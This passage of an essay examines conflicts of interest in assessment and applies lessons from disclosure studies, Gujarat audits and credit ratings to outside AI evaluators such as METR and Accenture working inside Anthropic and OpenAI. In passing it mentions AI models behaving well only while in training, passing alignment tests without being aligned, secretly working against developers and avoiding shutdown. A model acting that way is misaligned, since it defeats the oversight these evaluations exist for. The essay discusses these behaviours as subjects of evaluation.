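Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, a difference that was not statistically significant, and their errors grew by 30%. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who knew about the conflict, which psychologists call moral licensing.

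The average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because high and low guesses cancelled out. Even advisers without a conflict undervalued the jars, so an exaggerated suggestion sometimes moved an estimator closer to the truth. Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, with much more information and the same partner for all four rounds. Estimators discounted conflicted advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. But disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

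People also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain reports another experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their estimates. Warning the students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference. A reader who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may likewise keep their own estimate close to 10% after learning who benefits from the figure.

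Later research is less pessimistic. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that experiments disagree, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms seem to reduce the harm in some of them. But they object that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. This applies strongly to AI companies, whose safety staff mostly believe what they write. Disclosure is more useful when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in 2014 that the prospect of disclosing a conflict led many such advisers to avoid it.

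Disclosure can also put social pressure on people who receive advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) reviews experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. A minister might feel this pressure in a meeting with a chief executive, though someone reading a system card at home would not.

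People who write disclosures may underestimate how much a conflict of interest affects them. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which doctors considered gifts from drug companies less influential than patients did. Advice from someone without the interest can help readers correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

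Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give a good example of disclosure in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for protecting AI systems from theft and attack. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and two of the three own shares in it. They name the recommendations that could enlarge Irregular's market, including standards for red-teaming (simulated attacks) and protocols for auditing AI companies. They also state that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews on which the agenda's rankings are based. Readers therefore know to look more closely at the red-teaming standards, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

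The think tank RAND gave reviewers with no financial interest the disclosure of conflicts of interest before they checked the agenda. Gekker and colleagues cite research that such disclosure makes reviewers more critical. But in a trial of about 1,500 manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, published in 2019, reviewers who saw the authors' conflicts gave similar ratings to those who did not. RAND also asked its reviewers whether the method could have favoured the companies involved, and this question probably helped more than disclosure alone.

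Epoch AI, a research institute, disclosed a conflict of interest much too late. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch revealed the funding the same day, in an updated version of its paper. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on them, and conceded that Epoch itself should have been more open.

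When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so this result does not show that the company cheated. But the mathematicians needed to know about the funding before they agreed to contribute, and the disclosure in December came too late to inform that decision.

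### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

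Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under the new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
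2. A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the engineers. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

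Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system. The engineers found that 56% of readings met the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 84%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious. The new system reduced false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the new system.

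Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit. When a reading was over ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases. Truthful audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to severe penalties.

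The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false reports, because a few plants with extreme readings affect it strongly. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The engineers might also have started colluding with the auditors if the experiment had run longer than two years. The regulator found the results convincing enough to assign auditors at random across the state from 2015, with the plants paying a fixed fee.

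### Credit ratings before 2008

The rating of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis shows how badly assessment can go when the client chooses the assessor. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate their safety. Banks needed good ratings because many pension funds could buy only highly rated securities, and a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could give its business to another.

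*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) reports a US Senate investigation's finding that the three largest credit rating agencies doubled their combined revenue to more than $6 billion a year between 2002 and 2007. Of the securities backed by subprime (high-risk) mortgages and given the top rating, AAA, 93% of those from 2006 and 91% of those from 2007 had since fallen to "junk" status. One S&P analyst complained in an email about having to "massage" the numbers for risky mortgages "to preserve market share". S&P also built a stricter model for new ratings in 2006 but did not apply it to securities it had already rated. Doing so would probably have led to downgrades and angered customers.

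The official inquiry into the crisis called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" (quoted in Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*), though four of its members dissented from the report. Besides the conflict of interest, Levin blamed fraud by lenders and models that lacked data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform. Even an honest agency would have struggled to rate a product without a track record, and evaluators of AI have the same difficulty.

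An earlier change at S&P provides a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays for ratings. Until 1974, S&P charged investors, while Moody's was already charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers and no different afterwards. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict was greater, such as those that would bring in higher fees.

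However, higher credit ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Later research found that agencies paid by issuers improved at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors, possibly because issuers gave them private information. An AI company might likewise share more information with an evaluator it has hired than with other evaluators. Changing who pays could therefore make an assessment less biased but also less informed, unless a law guarantees the evaluator access.

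Investors who pay for ratings have their own interests too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings depended on their investor client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the ratings. In India, rating agencies gave slightly better ratings to companies that also bought other services from them, and those companies defaulted more often than others with the same rating. A firm that audits an AI company's safety should therefore probably not also sell it consulting.

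### Who could pay for AI audits

Evaluators of AI live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the AI companies. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company's permission, as METR and Accenture do at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues warn that company-paid auditing could turn into rubber-stamping, and list several alternatives. Each has advantages and likely weaknesses:

| Who pays | Possible advantage | Likely weakness |
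|---|---|---|
| The AI company | It may share more information | The auditor wants repeat business |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover | They have little reason to care about damage above the policy's limit |
| A pool run by a regulator | The company cannot reward a kind auditor | Politicians can put pressure on the regulator |
| A levy on the industry | It provides steady money | The largest companies may dominate the body that spends it |
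| Business customers | They want a product that works | They gain little from tests for harm to other people |

Brundage and colleagues think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they reasonably do not recommend a payment model yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They have interests in the subject themselves, since several work for organisations that evaluate AI, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain if insurers took on a larger role.

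Money need not be the main obstacle. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $16.8 million, about as much as the funding METR announced from the Audacious Project in 2024.

The Gujarat system would be harder to copy, because random assignment has no effect unless several auditors can do the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI outside the companies. Many of their organisations specialise. For example, SecureBio assesses biological risks and Apollo Research looks mainly for deception.

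The repeat visits would be easier to copy for some risks than for others. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests of a model's ability to find software flaws and compare its scores with the first team's. No instrument can measure the chance that the model will one day escape human control, so the second team could only make its own judgment from the same evidence, and a disagreement would not show which team was wrong.

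Until there is better evidence, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also recommend a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This is the part of their plan most similar to the repeat visits in Gujarat, and a pilot could test whether it works.

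### Panels of experts

Governments often ask a panel to judge questions that no measurement can settle. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate science, adopted a written policy on conflicts of interest in 2011. The policy distinguishes a conflict, in which an author could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions, from a bias, which is a strongly held view. The IPCC tries to remove conflicts, and it tries to balance biases by choosing authors who disagree. It can make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique and whose conflict is manageable, in which case it discloses the conflict publicly.

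A dispute in the same year showed a weakness in this approach. The IPCC publicised a finding that renewable sources could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. The figure came from a scenario co-written by a Greenpeace campaigner who was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. Critics objected that he was judging his own work. Balance across a team does not prevent this, but a rule that authors step aside when the panel discusses their own research would.

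Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An advisory panel with members from about thirty countries comments on drafts, and AI companies can comment too, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report contains. This lets the companies point out mistakes without controlling the conclusions. Bengio's own safety nonprofit needs donors, so his judgments warrant the same caution as those of a company's reviewer.

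The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. This limit prevents one company from dominating the panel, but members from ten companies could still share an interest in light regulation, and members from ten nonprofits could still share a funder.

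There is little evidence that excluding people with conflicts changes what panels decide. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of American drug advisory committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one member disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members stood aside. Removing the votes of everyone with a conflict would not have changed the result of any meeting, though the study could not show whether members with conflicts had persuaded others.

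Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies could also create a new imbalance. Suppose 100 people understand a new training method, of whom 80 work for AI companies, ten for safety organisations and ten for universities with no such ties. If a panel represented these groups in proportion, 10% of its members would come from safety organisations, but excluding the companies' employees would raise that share to 50%. The panel would also lose most of the people who have used the method on the largest models.

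A better rule would let company experts give evidence and answer questions in public, while a panel of people without a direct financial interest writes the conclusions. Anyone who can easily sell the relevant shares could do so before joining, as Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan. The panel would still depend on company experts to disclose problems that only they know about. It could reduce this dependence by asking experts from rival companies about each other's methods, since they know enough to spot weaknesses and have a reason to point them out.

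### Adversarial collaboration and scored forecasts

Panels whose members disagree can settle on a sentence vague enough for everyone to sign. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted an alternative called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together, say in advance what each result would mean, and publish the outcome jointly. Neither side can then choose a test that only it could win, or dismiss the method once the result is known.

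The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Over several weeks they exchanged arguments and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. Neither group's estimate changed much. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

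The exercise did show that much of the dispute was about how soon things could go badly wrong. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%. Participants' interests may have contributed to their disagreement, but unfamiliarity with good arguments from the other side probably did not, because participants had spent weeks hearing them.

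Forecasts about nearer events can do more to reduce the effect of conflicts of interest, because someone can score them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 if she reports 10%, and 0.18 if she exaggerates to 40%. She therefore has a reason to be honest, provided she cares more about her score than about what she would gain elsewhere by exaggerating.

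Under this rule, the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament would receive a penalty of 0.83 for giving AI a 9% chance of gold at the mathematics Olympiad, and the superforecasters would receive 0.96 for giving it 2%. The specialists did slightly better, but both groups did badly, and one question is far too little evidence to decide whom to trust about extinction.

Forecasting scores are least useful for rare disasters. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance receives a penalty of 0.0001 and one who gave it 10% receives 0.01. Telling which forecaster was better would require many similar cases, and human extinction can happen only once. A warning can also lead people to prevent the disaster, which makes the forecaster look wrong.

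AI companies could let outsiders score their forecasts on questions that come up repeatedly. Before training each model, a company could publish its estimate of the probability that the model will cross each of the company's safety thresholds. After ten or twenty models, outsiders could see whether the company regularly underestimates these probabilities. For the score to be meaningful, someone other than the company would have to decide whether each model had crossed each threshold.

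## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 AI companies took up the idea of letting outside assessors work inside the company, a remedy that none of these experiments tested. An embedded evaluator works for another organisation but has nearly the same access as an employee to the company's models, records and staff. When Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September, he compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

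The main argument for embedding, made by Charnock and colleagues, is that tests shortly before release miss risks inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it stood to gain from the conclusion, but others can check the timing of the attack.

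### METR's access at Anthropic

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of outside access before embedding. Anthropic gave METR scores for Mythos 5.1 and other Anthropic models on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member, and ten business days of remote access to the model. METR (2026) did the work unpaid and let Anthropic edit the summary, as it later did with Mythos 5.2.

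On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a six-member METR team employee-like access. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026), and they work on company hardware in the company's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

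Losing the veto is a real change for Anthropic. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review that METR had agreed to under older terms, which let Anthropic block the review altogether. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and wrote that they expected different terms in future.

Under the approach to transparency it published in October, METR keeps the right to disclose that a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. Readers of a METR review should therefore know when a redaction matters, even if they don't know what was removed.

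Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, such as when a model behaves well only because it is in training. It also says they need independence, meaning they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but its embedded staff need the company's permission, computers and desks to work. They are therefore not operationally independent in any strict sense, and probably no embedded evaluator could be.

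Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, so it would have some reason to look hard for faults. That is also a conflict of interest, but it might offset the leanings of evaluators who want Anthropic to do well.

### The contract with Accenture

Anthropic's other large evaluator is Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty will attack models to find their weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

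Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in announcing the arrangement, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. This statement is candid, and legislators can quote it, but it does not make the arrangement more independent.

Accenture's fee may be a smaller conflict of interest than its business helping clients use Claude. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its models, and Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It would be awkward for Accenture to find Claude unsafe after recommending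 it to clients.

Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture could therefore survive a quarrel with Anthropic better than a firm with only one AI partner, but it would still lose business if its clients became afraid of AI in general.

### What METR's reviews changed

METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports before it began working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February report on AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR replied that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up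 research dangerously before fully automating it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and it recommended measures that would give earlier warning of progress. By August, Anthropic's private report contained such measures, though the company may have planned them anyway.

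The most important review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This appears to be the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than, for example, more computing power. Crossing the threshold is a warning that people may soon have much less time between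 model generations to find and fix problems. It does not mean that a particular model is dangerous.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

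An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. In its main analysis, METR used a score that combines many benchmarks and found that it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The outcome therefore depended on the burden of proof, because Anthropic could honestly say that it had not found itself above the threshold but could not have shown that it was below it.

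Anthropic and METR may also have been answering slightly different questions. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August estimate as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas METR compared the present with the past. Most of METR's team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. If progress rose from 10 units a year to 20, and AI accounted for eight of the extra ten, the pace without AI would be 12. AI would then be making the work about 1.7 times as fast, even though the pace had doubled. Both statements could therefore be true, but the policy is about whether the pace has doubled.

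In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The system card and the latest prospectus are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

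There is little evidence that Anthropic gave way to its evaluator, though it looks that way. Anthropic had seen METR's findings before publication, since it had to decide what to redact. It also had lawyers checking a prospectus for anything that shareholders might later say it had left out. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR may have brought the announcement forward by a few weeks or had no effect on it.

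The finding was also not clearly unwelcome to Anthropic. Amodei had been arguing since September that AI was speeding up its own development, and a company whose models double the pace of its research is attractive to investors. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days after the second amendment. A finding in the same week that a model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

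Inside access did let METR cast doubt on one impressive number. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run and may learn nothing from the result.

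### What readers could not see

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with its researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of this work came before the October announcement, so it is only partly a test of embedding outside evaluators.

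METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

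Anthropic has a respectable reason for the redactions. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing methods that would help five other companies speed up would make it worse. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. McCandlish gave both reasons and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic would have withheld if it had cared only about safety.

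Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and complains that Anthropic redacted material on this point. Readers who want to know whether the doubling will continue must therefore rely mostly on METR's judgment. METR was far from certain even about the present pace, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

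Earlier reviews, in which evaluators had less access, withheld less from readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents might run out of control inside a company. According to METR, the companies approved which private evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. Except where it said otherwise, METR had no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. These reviews covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the more an evaluator learns about how a company builds its models, the less of that the company will let the public read.

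### The case against METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September before the six evaluators moved in, the blogger Gyges (2026) answers "No." Gyges begins with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges thinks several people at METR would have to withdraw by that standard, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

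That suggestion is good and would take METR little effort. METR discloses more than most evaluators, but "some staff" leaves unclear whether the people with friends at Anthropic are the ones assessing Anthropic. METR also has a tie to OpenAI that critics mention less often. The evaluator began inside the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, and he joined OpenAI's board in September.

Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise be expensive. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. The free use of models is the more serious concern, because an evaluator that needs it for all its research has a reason to avoid quarrelling with any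 company that provides it.

METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. METR has told reporters that it has about 35, so the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff. Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. That is true of Anthropic's work as a whole, but auditors usually check a sample. Six people who could choose which decisions to examine without warning the company might find a good deal.

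Karpf is more worried about pay. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he thinks an evaluator who sits beside its employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. The one-fifth is his illustration, not METR's pay scale, but Bak-Coleman found that one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment that autumn. Anthropic's own criteria make the pay gap harder to close, because an independent evaluator may not own the shares that have made its employees rich. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would help, though they might also discourage good people from doing the work.

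Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. The comparison fits Accenture better than METR, which sells nothing to Anthropic. Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for its audit and about $27 million for other services, so an honest audit could have cost it far more than the audit fee.

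Both critics reject Amodei's comparison with banking. The law requires bank supervisors to be there, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this. Doing so would harm the company, because it has publicly promised this access and journalists would ask what METR had found. That gives METR some protection against being thrown out over one harsh report, but much less against Anthropic gradually refusing more requests and holding fewer meetings. Nobody outside would notice that gradual loss of access unless METR complained.

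Gyges goes further and calls Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie" meant to sabotage real regulation. The evidence does not support that. Amodei has since asked for a law requiring evaluators inside AI companies, which would give them the legal standing that Gyges says they lack. METR's reviews are also harsher than one would expect from a group of friends. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion. But both times METR has agreed with the conclusion that matters most to the company, that the risk from its models was low.

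### Publishing the evidence

Nine days after Gyges's essay, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which can serve as a partial answer. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because an auditor needs definite claims and settled methods. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to pass it.

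She therefore wants outside investigators to act more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could use the evidence to reach their own judgments on hard questions. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could join in. Companies could copy one another's safety methods in detail. Everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

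Publishing the evidence answers the charge of bias better than any declaration of independence, because it then matters much less who lives with whom. Cotra's example is METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face, about which she writes that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

The same was not true of METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later. This is probably because a detailed account of why Anthropic's research has doubled in speed might help its rivals train better models, while an account of how agents broke into another company's computers gives OpenAI's rivals little such help. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but her proposal works least well for the question that worries her most, how quickly AI is improving itself. On that question, readers have to rely on the judgment of an evaluator whose independence they have some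 reason to doubt.

A partial solution would be to show the unredacted evidence to a second group, with different funders and personal ties, and let it publish whether it agreed. The same EconoTimes article about METR's access cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

### OpenAI and the December deadline

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors good choices but thinks the agreements fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

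OpenAI tailors evaluators' access to each project. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer.

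OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. That is a clearer limit than any Anthropic has announced. Another term is worse because it stops Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, but the company still has a good deal of control over one of the main benefits of working inside it, hearing from people who know where the problems are. Those people may already be cautious, since OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact there in October, for disputed reasons.

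Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

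The accord will soon require more companies to find auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check the companies against.

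The deadline also gives the companies four weeks to hire from a field of a few hundred people, some of whom already work with Anthropic or OpenAI. A large consultancy can supply staff much faster than a nonprofit, so the rush may favour firms like Accenture that also sell AI services. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline or picks a lenient auditor will face embarrassment at most.

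### What a working audit would still need

The Gujarat experiment suggests several features to look for, and bank supervision suggests others. Anthropic's two main arrangements have few of them:

| Feature | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the assessor | No | No |
| Someone other than the company pays | Yes, apart from free use of models | No |
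| Access close to an employee's | Yes | Promised |
| Freedom to publish | Yes, subject to redaction | No agreed standard |
| A second team repeats part of the work | None announced | None announced |
| A legal right to stay | No | No |
| A regulator must act on a bad finding | No | No |

Access has improved the most. Until this year, nobody outside Anthropic could have learned that its private estimate was closer to the threshold than its public one. An embedded evaluator with friends at the company discovered this, which is enough to show that embedding can produce information the public would not otherwise get.

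The last row describes what is probably the most serious gap. Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution mainly where an honest audit was likely to bring a severe penalty. When METR concluded that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold, no law required the company to act. Three weeks later, Anthropic postponed training its next model, but Amodei gave alignment and security as the reasons and did not present the delay as a response to METR.

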